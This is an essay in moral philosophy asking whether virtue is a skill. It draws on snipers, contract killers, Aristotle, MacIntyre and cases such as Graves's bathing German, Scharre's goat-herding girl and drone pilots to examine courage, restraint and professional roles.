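Stichter's second argument is better. He imagines a chess master who throws a game because of an illegal bet. Losing doesn't make her less skilled, and losing without anyone noticing may even require unusual skill. So far he agrees with Aristotle. But Stichter thinks we can also judge her as a performer, and by that standard her weaker opponent, who was trying to win, did better because he was committed to the game. Similarly, a surgeon who recommends unnecessary operations for the money may perform them beautifully and still be a bad doctor. If we can criticise skilled people for their motives, then virtue could still be a skill even though we criticise people's motives when we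 judge their virtue.

A contract killer who accepts double his fee to miss is in the same position as the chess master. He has let down his client and his trade, and a killer who never takes such bribes is more committed to the practice. But the bribed killer left his target alive, and hardly anyone would accept a ranking of the two by their commitment to killing for hire as a moral ranking.

Stichter knows that commitment is not enough. He says that a man could be an expert torturer, fully responsive to the demands of torture, without having the practical wisdom to realise that he ought to stop. He also imagines a tennis player who stops to help at a car accident on her way to a match, knowing that she will miss it. She has judged correctly that saving lives matters more than tennis, but this does not make her a better tennis player.

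The third sniper is like her, and his restraint does not make him a better shot. Stichter therefore concedes that virtue, unlike other skills, requires people to judge which ends are worth pursuing. He still calls virtues skills, because he thinks they are the skills that deal with moral matters and so need practical wisdom.

### The good occupant of a role

Dougherty thinks that Stichter has noticed something important but wrongly attributed it to skill rather than to the role. A retired doctor may keep all her surgical skill, but nobody criticises her for no longer operating. A working doctor is open to that criticism because of her role. Besides, being able to judge someone's commitment does not mean that she has any.

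Dougherty therefore compares the virtuous person with the good doctor. Someone who is good in a skilled role has the skill and reliably carries out a task within a practice such as medicine or tennis. In at least some roles, the best practitioners also care about the practice for its own sake. Dougherty asks us to imagine Serena Williams winning Wimbledon and then saying that she didn't care about tennis and had played only for the prize money. He thinks this would count against her as a tennis player, even though she had just played superbly.

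Comparing the virtuous person to a good occupant of a role lets Dougherty answer each of Aristotle's contrasts between skill and virtue. An archer who deliberately misses in a competition is no less skilled, but he is a worse competitor. Good occupants of some roles do act for the sake of the activity itself. A good doctor need not, as a doctor, know what makes a whole life go well, but she knows what it is to do well in her role, and Dougherty considers this close enough to practical wisdom for an analogy. He concludes that being virtuous is being a good occupant of a role that involves skill, and that the skill is knowing how to live.

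This improves on comparing the virtuous person to someone who merely has good technique, and it fits how people talk about doctors and teachers. It is less helpful with the contract killer. Dougherty allows that some roles, such as that of a thief, are bad for society. If a killer for hire has a role too, a man who loved the work for its own sake might well fill it better than one who hated it and needed the money, though he would be more frightening. Dougherty doesn't have to call him good, because he leaves it to virtue and practical wisdom to evaluate a person's roles and fit them together into a life. But that means deciding which ends are worth having, and Aristotle thought this was where virtue went beyond skill.

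### What is left of the difference

Of Aristotle's contrasts between skill and virtue, the one about motive is the weakest once we compare virtuous people with skilled people instead of with skills, since many musicians play for the sake of playing. The contrast about deliberate mistakes holds for skills but fails for at least some roles. The contrast about ends is the strongest, because Stichter and Dougherty both end up accepting a version of it.

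Schuster (2023), in *The Skill Model*, poses a dilemma for virtue ethicists who hold that acts are right because a virtuous person would do them. We judge ordinary skills by standards that do not depend on the performer. A good fried egg has set whites and a runny yolk, and a cook is good because she can make eggs like that. If virtue resembles cooking, the standards of right action must not depend on the virtuous person either, and she counts as virtuous because her actions tend to meet them. If instead she has to work out for herself which ends make up a good life, virtue is so unlike cooking that the comparison can't explain how she does it.

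A marksman becomes an expert by looking at the hole in the target and correcting his aim thousands of times. A contract killer who accepts a job he should have refused gets no comparable feedback and is paid as usual. Schuster quotes Stichter's later admission that living well is a "very broad and vague" target, which makes it hard to tell whether one is succeeding.

The philosopher Cheng-hung Tsai has replied that ordinary skills also involve choosing ends. People who swim for exercise and people who swim competitively both want to be at ease in the water, but they have to decide what that means in their own case. This makes skill more like virtue, though a difference remains. A competition marksman may care about tight groups and an army sniper about hitting with the first shot, each for good reasons, but these choices don't help either of them decide whether he ought to be shooting at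 people.

Someone might also build the moral limit into the skill. Schuster discusses expert firefighters, who evidently learn to balance protecting their crews, the public and property. An army could likewise teach its snipers that their task is to hit lawful targets without hitting children, and drill them until they held fire automatically. The third sniper's restraint would then be part of his skill, and an instructor would be right to grade him highly for it.

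Someone had to decide that snipers should be trained to spare children. A sniper who spares them only because he was trained to will presumably shoot them once the army changes the training. One who sees for himself why a child's life matters has a reason to object to the change.

Virtues probably still contain a good deal of skill. Stichter borrows an example from the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, in which a child is being swept down a river. A well-meaning man jumps straight in and cannot catch up, while a practically wise one runs along the bank and jumps in well ahead of the child. Both care about the child, but only the second knows how to save her. If we add good judgement about ends to such skill, it does not matter very much whether we call the combination a skill, as long as we remember that the contract killer has the skill without the good judgement.

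### The murderer's courage

Courage is hard to classify as either a skill or a virtue. Suppose the contract killer has to cross a guarded courtyard to reach his firing position. He is afraid and knows the guards will shoot him if they see him, but he goes anyway. It would be odd to call him a coward. Yet Aquinas, following Augustine, holds that nobody can make bad use of a virtue, and the killer seems to make bad use of his courage.

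The tests that separate skill from virtue give conflicting results for his courage. If he had turned back at the wall out of fear, he could not have answered a charge of cowardice by saying that he did it deliberately, so by the test of deliberate mistakes his courage is like justice rather than marksmanship. But he can use his courage for any purpose he likes, which makes it like marksmanship by the test of misuse.

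Those who want to keep Aquinas's principle can say that the killer has only a raw form of courage. Aristotle thinks that people, like animals, may be brave or self-controlled from birth. He calls this natural virtue, to distinguish it from virtue in the strict sense, which requires practical wisdom. He says that such qualities are harmful when reason does not guide them, just as a strong body that cannot see may fall heavily. This description fits a reckless boy better than it fits the killer, who may have trained himself to master his fear and who knows what he is doing. But the killer lacks practical wisdom, so on Aristotle's account his courage cannot be virtue in the strict sense, however hard he has worked at it.

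Foot's answer in *Virtues and Vices* stays closer to ordinary speech. She notices that people will say a murder took courage but may balk at calling it a courageous act. She compares courage to a poison. A substance can be a poison without acting as one wherever it is found, and courage can likewise be a virtue without operating as one when a murderer uses it for bad ends. On this view, we can admit that the killer has courage without giving him credit for using it in the courtyard. It also explains why "a courageous act" sounds wrong here, since the phrase suggests that courage is operating as a virtue.

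This works well for a man who is brave in good causes and then commits one murder. It works less well for a killer who has only ever taken risks to kill people. Foot accepts that in some people a trait of this sort regularly fails to operate as a virtue, and gives the example of people who are too industrious. But then the only reason to call this killer's courage a virtue is that the same trait does good in other people, which gives us no reason to think better of him.

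Julia Driver goes further in *Uneasy Virtue* (2001). She argues that a character trait is a moral virtue if it systematically produces good effects, and that a person can have it without good motives or practical wisdom. Schuster quotes her later, broader definition, on which the virtues might include "any mental quality that (systematically) produces utility".

Whether this makes the killer's courage a virtue depends on whose courage we consider. Courage in general probably does far more good than harm, since people need it to rescue strangers, report crimes and stand up to bullies. If we judge by courage in general, the killer has a virtue that he uses for murder. If we judge only by the effects of his own courage, he has no virtue, because his courage has benefited only his clients and done great harm to others. But then another man with the same nerve and the same indifference to whom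 he shoots would have a virtue if his employers had always sent him to rescue hostages. Driver would accept this, since she thinks that virtue depends on a trait's effects. Aristotle and Aquinas would attribute the second man's good record to luck in his employers.

Driver's broader definition also makes it harder to exclude marksmanship from the virtues. A police sniper's calm and judgement of distance are mental qualities, and if he has spent his career saving hostages, they have systematically produced good effects. Driver could return to the narrower definition and say that a skill is not a trait of character. That is surely right, but she would then have to distinguish skills from traits of character by something other than their effects.

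## Courage, training and restraint in soldiers

Armies look at character as well as aim when they choose snipers. According to the BBC's *What goes on in the mind of a sniper?*, more than 60 per cent of the students on the US Marines' sniper course fail it, and applicants must already show "a high degree of maturity, equanimity and common sense". The instructors may want these seemingly moral qualities for a practical reason, since an excitable man moves too soon and the enemy sees him.

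Steadiness is the weakest candidate for a virtue. Slow breathing and a low pulse help a sniper shoot accurately, but he deserves no more moral credit for them than for good eyesight. Patience seems a stronger candidate, but the ability to lie still for nine hours isn't enough to show that virtue, since a contract killer who loses his temper with waiters can have it too.

"Restraint" can mean waiting for a better shot or giving up the hit altogether. A sniper who waits for the wind to drop does so to make a hit more likely, and the contract killer does this as well as anyone. The third sniper gave up the hit, and if he did so for the child's sake, his restraint has some claim to be a virtue.

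The tests of misuse and motive were inconclusive about a murderer's courage, but a soldier in a just war isn't misusing his. Aristotle thought it was often a mistake to call such a soldier brave for staying calm under fire, though it seems natural to do so.

### Why experienced soldiers may only look brave

In the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes five states that people confuse with courage. Three are anger, optimism and ignorance of the danger. The fourth is the courage of citizens who stand firm because their city punishes cowards and honours brave men. He thinks this comes closest to real courage, because it rests on shame and a desire for something noble. The fifth is experience, and his main example is the professional soldier.

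War is full of false alarms, and an experienced soldier knows which ones to ignore, so he looks brave beside a recruit who doesn't. The poet Robert Graves, a British infantry officer in the First World War, described learning this in a letter from the trenches in May 1915. He could already disregard an artillery duel or machine-gun fire at the next company, and pick out the faint plop of a mortar aimed at him.

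A veteran also knows how to use his weapons and protect himself. Aristotle compares such soldiers to armed men fighting unarmed ones and to trained athletes competing against amateurs. Among athletes, he says, the best fighters are the strongest and fittest, who need not be the bravest.

So the professional's confidence is largely a correct estimate of his chances, and he loses it if the enemy turns out to have more men or better equipment. Aristotle says that professionals are then the first to run, while citizen troops stay and die because they think it disgraceful to run, as happened in a battle at a temple of Hermes. The professionals had faced the danger only because they believed they were stronger, and they feared death more than disgrace.

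A sniper whose target doesn't know he is there has about as large an advantage as any soldier gets. We learn very little about his courage from his calm in that situation. We would learn more if an enemy sniper found his position, or if he had to leave it to help a wounded man.

Aristotle was generalising from the wars he knew when he claimed that professional soldiers are the first to run, and modern armies work hard to prevent this. Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, quote the military historian Richard Holmes, who found that comradeship can be stronger than the fear of death. They also cite the psychologist Norman Dixon's view that most men fear disgrace more than injury, and that military training uses this fear. If that is right, a modern professional resembles Aristotle's citizen soldier more than his mercenary. He would still fall a little short of real courage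 if he stood firm mainly because of what his comrades would think of him.

Training also complicates another of Aristotle's tests of courage. He says that fearlessness in a sudden alarm shows more courage than fearlessness in a foreseen danger, because we can prepare for a foreseen danger by reasoning, whereas our response to a sudden one comes from our character. But armies drill soldiers to respond well to an ambush without thinking, so a soldier's response to a surprise reveals character only if the soldier hasn't practised for that kind of surprise.

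In the next chapter Aristotle says that the better and happier a brave man is, the more he loses by dying, and that he knows this. Aristotle thinks he is no less brave for feeling that loss, and perhaps braver. Aristotle then remarks that such men may not make the best soldiers. Less brave men who have nothing else good in their lives may do better, because they are ready to face danger and will trade their lives for small gains.

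Aristotle's suggestion is the opposite of General Hackett's view that a bad man cannot be a good soldier. Aristotle puts it cautiously, and a general might reply that men who risk their lives for small gains will also fight for the other side if it pays them. But if Aristotle is even partly right, someone can be a good soldier without being courageous, even though courage is the virtue we most associate with soldiers.

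Baldari (2018), in *Soldierly Virtue*, says that Aristotle did not distinguish the virtue of soldiers from that of civilians, because in Greece they were usually the same men. This fits the citizens who died at the temple. But Aristotle also knew of men for whom war was a trade, such as the professionals who ran away, and he didn't think their trade made them brave. This leaves open whether soldiering has virtues of its own.

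### Graves and the bathing German

In his memoir *Good-bye to All That*, Graves describes the only time he refrained from shooting a German who was neither wounded nor a prisoner. He was sniping from a concealed loophole in the support line when he saw, through his telescopic sight, a man taking a bath about seven hundred yards away. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he gave the rifle to the sergeant with him and said, "Here, take this. You're a better shot than I am." The sergeant hit the man, but Graves had not stayed to watch.

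The American political philosopher Michael Walzer discusses this story and four others in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). The poet Wilfred Owen was with troops who did not shoot at a lone German running towards them with his arms stretched out like a diver's, because he looked too funny. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell held his fire when a man ran along the enemy parapet holding up his trousers. Raleigh Trevelyan, a British soldier in Italy in the Second World War, told one of his men to scare off a German who had wandered out into the sunrise. The Italian lieutenant Emilio Lussu had an Austrian officer in his sights when the man lit a cigarette, and Lussu wanted one too.

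Walzer calls such men "naked soldiers", though only one was undressed. In each story, something ordinary makes the enemy stop looking like a threat, and the man with the rifle sees someone much like himself. Walzer thinks the right to life rests on this recognition.

But Walzer doesn't conclude that shooting these men would have violated their rights. Soldiers belong to a class of people who are armed and trained to fight, and under the rules of war the enemy may attack them at any time, even while they are bathing, unless they are wounded or captured. He therefore treats the refusals as acts of kindness that resemble going beyond one's duty, except that the soldier does less than he may instead of more than he must. He also thinks they came more from feeling than from principle. Orwell wrote that you "don't feel like" shooting such a man, which is different from saying that you shouldn't.

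Kindness of this sort may put other people at risk. A sergeant in Trevelyan's unit complained that they should have killed the German, since his friends would now learn exactly where the British trenches were. If the sergeant was right about the risk, sparing the German may have been unfair to the men in the trench.

Walzer hesitates to call Graves's dislike a moral feeling, and compares it to an officer and gentleman's disdain for unheroic conduct. Graves also gave the rifle to the sergeant, which adds to the doubt. If the man's nakedness was a reason to let him live, it was as good a reason for the sergeant as for Graves, but the only reason Graves gave the sergeant for handing over the rifle was about marksmanship.

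Lussu did better in almost the same situation. He believed the war was justified and that it was his duty to fire, but he told the corporal beside him that he wouldn't fire on a man alone like that, and asked whether the corporal would. The corporal said he wouldn't either.

Graves might have defended himself by saying that the German was a lawful target and that his side should not lose a shot because he was squeamish. A surgeon whose hands shake because the patient is a friend is right to call in a colleague, but the surgeon wants the operation to go ahead. If Graves likewise wanted the German dead and only preferred not to do the shooting himself, he showed no restraint towards the German. If he wanted the German to live, he gave up on that very easily.

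He did think that German lives were worth something. According to Religion & Liberty Online, he would take a one-in-five risk to kill a German sniper and a one-in-twenty risk to save a German life in no man's land. Sparing the man in the bath would have been far less risky. He only had to keep hold of the rifle, or tell the sergeant to leave the man alone. He avoided doing the killing and seeing it done, so "evasion" seems the fairer word. To his credit, he recorded the story in a form that lets readers make that judgement.

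### The girl with the goats

In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) discusses a harder test of restraint, from *Army of None* (2018) by the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre. In 2004 Scharre was in Afghanistan with a sniper team that the army had sent to the Pakistani border to scout Taliban fighters' routes. Some villagers spotted the soldiers, and soon afterwards a girl of five or six came towards them with a couple of goats. She made a thin pretence of herding the goats, but she was there as a lookout for the Taliban.

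According to Scharre, the laws of war allowed the team to kill her. She was taking part in the fighting by acting as a lookout, which made her a lawful target despite her age. Some lawyers would instead call her a civilian directly participating in hostilities, but such a civilian also loses her protection while participating.

The team did not shoot the girl, and the mission failed. When the men talked it over later, nobody mentioned shooting her as an option. Scharre writes that they all knew, without needing to say so, that it would have been wrong. He accepts that war forces terrible choices on soldiers, but says this was not one of them.

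Unlike the child in the example of the third sniper, who was a bystander, this girl was the lawful target. The soldier who would shoot anybody the rules allowed would have had no reason to spare her, and a marksman would have seen a slow target walking in the open. The mission also gave the men a reason to stop her from reporting their position. Their reason for holding fire had to come from something other than the rules, their marksmanship or the mission.

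Hovd, summarising Aristotle, says that the moral virtues move us to act by shaping how we perceive the world. The philosopher John McDowell argues that a virtuous person does not always weigh one consideration against another, because some considerations silence others. Scharre's story fits this description. As he tells it, killing the girl was not an option for the men because she was a small child, and they did not weigh her life against the mission.

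Nobody on Scharre's team mentioned shooting the girl, but that proves little in itself. A unit that beats its prisoners may never discuss stopping, because stopping doesn't occur to anyone. We admire the team's silence because we already believe they were right about the girl. We also have the story from only one of them. The case is easy in one respect, since few people can see a five-year-old as an enemy. We would have learned more about the team's judgement if the child had been a fifteen-year-old boy with a radio.

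The US Navy SEAL Chris Kyle faced a different choice in Iraq in 2003. The BBC reports that he saw a woman, with a child close by, approaching American troops with a grenade in her hand. He asked himself whether he had permission to fire, whether it was right, and whether lawyers would come after him. He decided that either she or his fellow Americans would die, and he fired. His ordinary work as a sniper had raised moral questions as well as worries about prison.

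Shannon Vallor, who writes about virtue and technology, argues that soldiers can acquire courage and discipline only in war, where success and failure have lifelong moral consequences, and not in a classroom or simulator. Hovd objects that most modern soldiers see too little fighting to form a habit from it. He adds that if only war could teach people to judge soldiers' conduct, civilians would be unqualified to oversee an army.

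Vallor and Hovd both discuss Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot in Vietnam. On 16 March 1968, US soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in the village of Son My, in what became known as the My Lai massacre. Thompson realised what was happening and landed his helicopter between the advancing troops and the villagers fleeing them. Vallor treats this as a model of military virtue. Hovd points out that Thompson may have brought much of that virtue with him from home. He grew up in Georgia in a family that valued integrity and condemned the racism around them, and he had been a Boy Scout and active in the Episcopal church.

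Hovd's view is very plausible for Scharre's team, who surely knew before they joined the army that it is wrong to shoot small children. It explains Thompson less convincingly, because some of the men doing the killing had presumably also been to church and joined the Scouts.

### What thirty snipers said about their targets

*Israeli snipers in the Al-Aqsa intifada* (Bar and Ben-Ari, 2005) examines how snipers usually see the people they shoot, a question that individual stories cannot answer. It draws on interviews with 30 Israeli military snipers who had served during the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, and challenges a common scholarly view that soldiers must dehumanise their enemies to kill them. Neta Bar, an anthropologist, told the BBC that she chose snipers because they shoot at individual people, while pilots and tank drivers shoot at large targets such as buildings. A sniper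 sees his target clearly and may have to watch him for hours or days.

Bar reported that the snipers' usual word for the people they had killed was the Hebrew for "human being", which literally means "son of Adam". The snipers almost never called them targets or compared them to animals or machines, and some said that the dead men had been legitimate warriors. In the published abstract, however, Bar and Ben-Ari write that the snipers distanced themselves in ways meant to dehumanise the enemy, while also constantly recognising his humanity, and that they found killing both pleasurable and disturbing.

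One sniper watched through his scope as a family mourned the man he had just shot. He said he was sure the man was a good person who was loved by his friends and had acted out of ideology. But he believed the shot had prevented the killing of innocent people, "so we are not sorry about it".

Orwell did not feel like shooting a man he saw as a fellow creature, but this sniper shot a man he saw the same way. If the sniper was right that the shot saved innocent lives, he may have seen the situation more clearly than a soldier who needs to believe that all his enemies are monsters. If he was wrong, recognising the man's humanity did not stop him. Restraint therefore requires a sniper not only to notice that his target is human but also to judge what follows from that, and he can judge wrongly. A soldier can also fail to see his targets' humanity and still be right to shoot. Kyle called the people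 he killed "savages", but this doesn't show that he was wrong to shoot the woman with the grenade.

How snipers describe their killings in interviews may differ from how they saw them at the time. The men Bar interviewed were all still on active duty and reported no trauma, but she suspected that many of them might have problems after returning to ordinary life. The BBC also interviewed Ilya Abishev, who had been a Soviet sniper in Afghanistan. In 1988 he was sure that he was defending the Afghan people, but he later felt ashamed of what he had done, which an interview during the war would not have shown.

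The setting may also affect snipers' choice of words. Nurit Kedar's documentary *One Shot* consists largely of interviews with Israeli snipers, who constantly refer to their victims as "the target", according to MIFF, the Melbourne film festival. That is nearly the opposite of what Bar heard. The film needed the army's permission, and Haaretz's *One Shot* (2016) reports that the military censor made cuts against the film-makers' will. The same sniper may also say "target" when describing an operation and "human being" when an anthropologist asks him about killing.

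Interviews also cannot show whether the snipers shot the right people. Human Rights Watch's *Promoting Impunity* (2005) reports that Israeli security forces killed more than 1,600 Palestinian civilians who were not involved in hostilities between September 2000 and November 2004, including at least 500 children. By May 2004 the army had opened criminal investigations into 74 alleged cases of unlawful lethal force. These figures cover all Israeli forces and are not evidence about Bar's thirty men in particular, but they suggest that outsiders could rarely check a soldier's account of whom he had shot and why.

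The Irish Times column *‘That was my first elimination’* (2025), about a later war, is much harsher. It responds to a media investigation into how Israeli snipers killed four members of one Palestinian family on a single day in November 2023, and calls such snipers blind to the humanity of their victims. The column is a reason not to treat what thirty snipers said about themselves as true of snipers in general, though it doesn't refute the earlier study, which covered different men in a different war.

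### Drone pilots and the martial virtues

People have complained for centuries about soldiers who kill from a safe distance. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council of the Catholic Church condemned the "murderous art" of crossbowmen and archers as hateful to God. Walzer quotes an English writer on war who thought that shooting a lone sentry at long range could only be called murder. Drone warfare has revived the complaint, because some drone pilots work thousands of kilometres from anyone who could hurt them.

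The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2013 that four traditional martial virtues have little or no place in drone warfare. A pilot who is in no danger does not need courage. He cannot show loyalty by sharing his comrades' risks, and there seems to be something dishonourable about killing people who have no chance to fire back. Mercy requires compassion for a particular person, which Sparrow doubts a pilot can feel through a screen. Drone crews also often choose their targets as a team, so a single pilot may not be free to spare anyone.

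Rebera and Wood think that Sparrow exaggerates, because a pilot may still need courage to face psychological harm or to refuse to do something unethical. Sparrow replies that this is moral courage and not distinctively martial. Aristotle would probably have agreed, since he thought courage in the strict sense concerned death in battle. A distant drone pilot has the same advantage as Aristotle's professional soldier, but never loses it.

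On honour, defenders of drone pilots point out that soldiers may fire on enemies who are running away and cannot shoot back at that moment, because those enemies may regroup and attack again. The same reasoning applies to a drone strike if the people under the drone threaten the pilot's comrades. A pilot who protects comrades he will never meet can also be loyal to them.

Their main evidence about mercy comes from Ukraine. In 2023 Ukrainian pilots used drones to hunt the Russian draftee Ruslan Anitin through the trenches until he came out, raised his hands and begged for his life. The pilots suspected a trick but hesitated. After a short discussion, officers of Ukraine's 92nd Mechanized Brigade ordered the pilots to take him prisoner, and a drone guided him to the Ukrainian lines. The pilot who had first made contact with him said Anitin was an enemy who had killed Ukrainian soldiers, but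 added, "I still felt sorry for him."

This is good evidence against Sparrow's claim that nobody can feel compassion through a screen, but weaker evidence against the rest of his argument. The officers made the decision, roughly as he predicted. Sparrow defines mercy as holding back from harm that would have been justified, but sparing Anitin may have been a legal duty, because he was trying to surrender and soldiers may not attack an enemy who has clearly surrendered. Rebera and Wood acknowledge that Ukrainian pilots work close to the front and are in almost constant danger, so the story is weak evidence about pilots who are perfectly safe.

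Other writers would rely less on virtue and more on rules. Neil Renic argues that as submarines and sniping, and later drones, let soldiers fight at less risk, the ideal of the good soldier shifted from accepting danger towards professional restraint and following the rules of war. Marcus Schulzke argues that rules make soldiers' conduct more uniform and easier to check than appeals to character do. It is fair to expect a rested drone pilot in a safe building to interpret a complicated rule, which an infantryman under fire may not have time to do.

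Rebera and Wood reply that rules are simple mainly in simple cases, and that in hard cases someone has to interpret them, which takes practical wisdom. They add that when a rule is very clear but it is very unclear what a virtuous person would do, we should suspect that the rule is misleading. Scharre's team faced a sharper conflict, because the rule, as he understood it, clearly allowed them to kill the girl, and it was equally clear to them that they shouldn't.

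Schulzke could answer that armies should write a better rule that forbids soldiers to shoot small children who act as lookouts. Such a rule would protect children from soldiers who see nothing wrong with shooting them. But someone would first have to see why the rule was needed, just as someone would have to see why snipers should be trained to spare children.

Rebera and Wood defend the "virtuous warrior", but they concede that virtue is no faster or more reliable a guide than rules in a real dilemma, and that someone who rejects virtue ethics can value practical wisdom just as highly. In their view, distance changes only how well placed a soldier is to think. A remote pilot has more time and less fear, so we should be slower to excuse his mistakes. The same reasoning applies to a sniper who has watched one man for two days before firing, since he can't blame a mistake on haste as an infantryman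 in an ambush can.

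## Whether a role can set its own virtues

Soldiers learn from their army what makes a good soldier, and lawyers learn mostly from other lawyers what makes a good lawyer. Some of the traits they learn to value would be alarming in a neighbour. A defence lawyer who makes a truthful witness look like a liar may earn her colleagues' respect. The philosophers Oakley and Cocking titled a chapter of their book on professional roles "Professional virtues, ordinary vices". If a role can turn an ordinary vice into a virtue, or create virtues of its own, then a soldier might be virtuous simply because he fills his role well, however he behaves at home.

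### The good citizen and the good man

In the third book of his *Politics*, Aristotle asks whether a good citizen and a good man have the same virtue. He compares citizens to sailors, who row, steer or keep a look-out. Each sailor needs an excellence suited to his job, but they all work for a safe voyage. Citizens also have different jobs and a common aim, keeping their community safe.

Aristotle takes the community to be its constitution, the arrangement of its offices, especially the highest ones. A good citizen is therefore someone who helps to preserve the constitution he lives under, so the qualities that make a good citizen differ between an oligarchy and a democracy. A good man has a single, complete virtue that is the same under every constitution. Aristotle concludes that someone can be a good citizen without being a good man.

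Law, in *Is Human Virtue a Civic Virtue?*, agrees with Richard Kraut that this doesn't strictly follow. Good eyesight is the same everywhere, and every country needs its drivers to have it even though the rules of the road differ. Similarly, every constitution might need its citizens to be good men. Law suggests that Aristotle also assumes good men are much rarer than good citizens, which is hard to dispute.

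Aristotle also argues that even in the best possible state, the citizens cannot all be good men. Since each of them still has to do his own job well, Aristotle concludes that what makes them good citizens can't be what makes a man good. He compares the citizens to a chorus, whose leader needs a different excellence from the performer standing next to him.

A sniper in an army is like the look-out on a ship. His comrades need him to see well, keep still and hit what he aims at, and a man who neglects his children can do all of this. If officers overthrow the government, the new rulers may find him just as useful as the old ones did.

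Aristotle makes an exception for rulers. A good ruler has to be a good and wise man, because ruling takes practical wisdom. Rulers and subjects both need the other virtues, though in different forms. But a subject needs only true opinion where a ruler needs practical wisdom. Aristotle compares the subject to a flute-maker and the ruler to a flute-player, presumably because the player knows how a flute should sound and the maker can take his word for it. People learn to rule by obeying, as a cavalry general learns by serving under another. So the virtues of the good citizen and the good man are the same in some states, but only for people who take part in governing or are able to.

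It is risky for a soldier to depend on true opinion. He may believe correctly that the men on his list are lawful targets, because careful and honest superiors drew it up. If their successors add a troublesome journalist, he will believe that the journalist is a lawful target too. The third sniper's superiors were right that the commander was a lawful target, but they couldn't have told the sniper that the commander would be carrying a child. The sniper needed some of the practical wisdom that Aristotle reserves for rulers.

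A good man can also live under a bad constitution. The Victorian scholar W. L. Newman concluded that, on Aristotle's account, such a man cannot be a good citizen without ceasing to be a good man. Aristotle counted democracy among the bad constitutions, and Law supposes that the kind Aristotle meant might survive only if enough citizens valued the freedom to do whatever they liked. A good man would despise that freedom. Law still argues that he can be a good citizen, because good men help keep even a defective constitution safe.

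That is plausible for a mildly defective state, where an honest juror makes the courts work better. It is less plausible for a tyranny that depends on informers. A good man will refuse to inform, and if enough people follow his example, the constitution will fall. By Aristotle's test he is then a bad citizen, though that seems to be a criticism of the constitution rather than of him.

### Practices and their internal goods

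Aristotle judges a citizen by how well he preserves his regime, so he has to allow that a bad regime can have good citizens. More recent philosophers have tried to connect roles and virtue more closely, most influentially Alasdair MacIntyre, whose *After Virtue* (1981) explains virtues through what he calls practices.

A practice is a complex, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. People come to understand these standards better, and sometimes raise them, by trying to meet them. MacIntyre says that chess, farming and architecture are practices, while noughts and crosses, planting turnips and bricklaying are not. Each practice has internal goods, which people can get only by taking part in it or in something very like it. Money and fame are external goods, since people can get them in many other ways.

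MacIntyre illustrates the difference between external and internal goods with a child who plays chess only because an adult has promised him sweets for winning. The child has no reason not to cheat if he can get away with it. If he later comes to enjoy the analysis and imagination that chess demands, he does have a reason, because cheating would get him the sweets but not what he now wants. MacIntyre provisionally defines a virtue as an acquired quality that enables us to achieve internal goods. People who want those goods have to admit their mistakes, give better players their due and take risks, so they need honesty, justice and courage. On this view, people in a role learn the ordinary virtues, not new ones created by the role.

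The contract killer resembles the child playing for sweets, because he would have every reason to fake the victim's death if he could still collect the fee. Soldiering is a much better candidate for a practice, and marksmanship is probably a technique within it, as planting turnips is within farming. A soldier who wants what soldiering has to offer must give honest reports to his spotter and take his turn in the exposed position.

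But suppose the killer has come to love the work. He studies the methods of older killers, takes on an apprentice and would be ashamed of a clumsy job. He and a few colleagues criticise one another's plans frankly and never cheat one another over fees. They seem to have a small practice, and they need honesty, courage and a kind of justice to sustain it.

MacIntyre saw the difficulty and accepted that practices can produce evil on particular occasions. He doubted whether an evil activity such as torture could be a practice, but he didn't want to rest his case on that doubt. He also accepted that a great violinist may be a vicious person, although he thought such people rely on the virtues of others to keep the practice going. Practices are only the first of three stages in his account of virtue. A virtue also has to contribute to the good of a whole human life, and to a tradition in which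 people go on asking what that good is. Bernacchio and Sinnicks add in *Practice, Reason, and the Good* that MacIntyre later thought his account needed a basis in human nature.

These additions give him a way to exclude the friendly band of killers. But the exclusion depends on a judgement about human life that a person who knew only the practice could not make. The killers' frankness with one another is real, and it would be valuable in people who did something else.

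### Professions that serve a human good

Oakley and Cocking apply the outside judgement at the start. In *A virtue ethics approach to professional roles* (2001), a chapter of their book, they argue that a good professional role must belong to a good profession. A good profession is committed to a key human good, one that is crucial in enabling people to flourish. We must also be able to show how the role contributes to the profession's goal.

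A good professional is then guided by what they call a "regulative ideal". *A practical philosophy for doctors?*, a review of the book, quotes their explanation that someone with such an ideal has taken in a standard of excellence so thoroughly that he can adjust his motives and conduct to fit it, or at least not to conflict with it. In medicine the ideal is health. A good doctor need not think about health while she chats to a patient about his garden, but she would break off if she noticed he was short of breath. The professional virtues are the traits that help her serve that ideal, and the review lists familiar ones, including compassion, truthfulness, courage and humility.

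This separates the soldier from the contract killer. Killing people for private clients serves no key human good, so it doesn't matter how discreet the killer is or how much he loves the work. The soldier's role can serve one, since people can hardly flourish while their neighbours are free to invade and kill them. If his army exists to prevent this and snipers help it do so, his patience and self-control can count as professional virtues.

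In *Virtue Ethics in the Contemporary Social and Political Realm*, Sean Cordell (2010) objects that the regulative ideal in such accounts leaves too much open, because real institutions promote health in some ways and not in others. A doctor can't decide from her devotion to health alone whether to see the sickest patient first or the one who has waited longest, and in practice she follows her hospital's rules. But if we say she acts well merely by carrying out whatever duties the hospital gives her, we assume without argument that those duties are good.

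Cordell's remedy is to ask what makes an institution a good one of its kind. He looks for a function and a human good that only that kind of institution can provide. A good family, for instance, provides something that a good school does not. He then considers hit-squads, which may also have a distinctive function and may bring power, security and wealth to a gangster and his friends. He answers that we want to get rid of hit-squads because they murder people, whatever their function. That is surely the right reason, but anyone could give it without a theory of roles, which shows that such a theory relies on other moral judgements.

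The soldier's case is also more complicated when people disagree about what his profession is for. A pacifist thinks there are better ways to protect whatever armies protect. A nationalist may say that the army exists to make the country great, and a cautious general that it exists to do what the elected government orders. They will list different military virtues, because ruthlessness may help to make a country great but is a bad quality in a man who guards a frontier.

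Writers inside armies often overlook this disagreement. In *Military Virtue in Practice*, Gray urges the Australian Army to cultivate its soldiers' characters. He says that integrity, courage and restraint are tactical assets and help the Army keep the public's trust, and that training in virtue makes a mission more likely to succeed. He may be right, but a successful mission can still be an invasion of a peaceful neighbour, and brave, self-controlled snipers would make the invaders more dangerous. Gray ties soldiers' characters to their nation's values, which addresses this problem only if those values are good.

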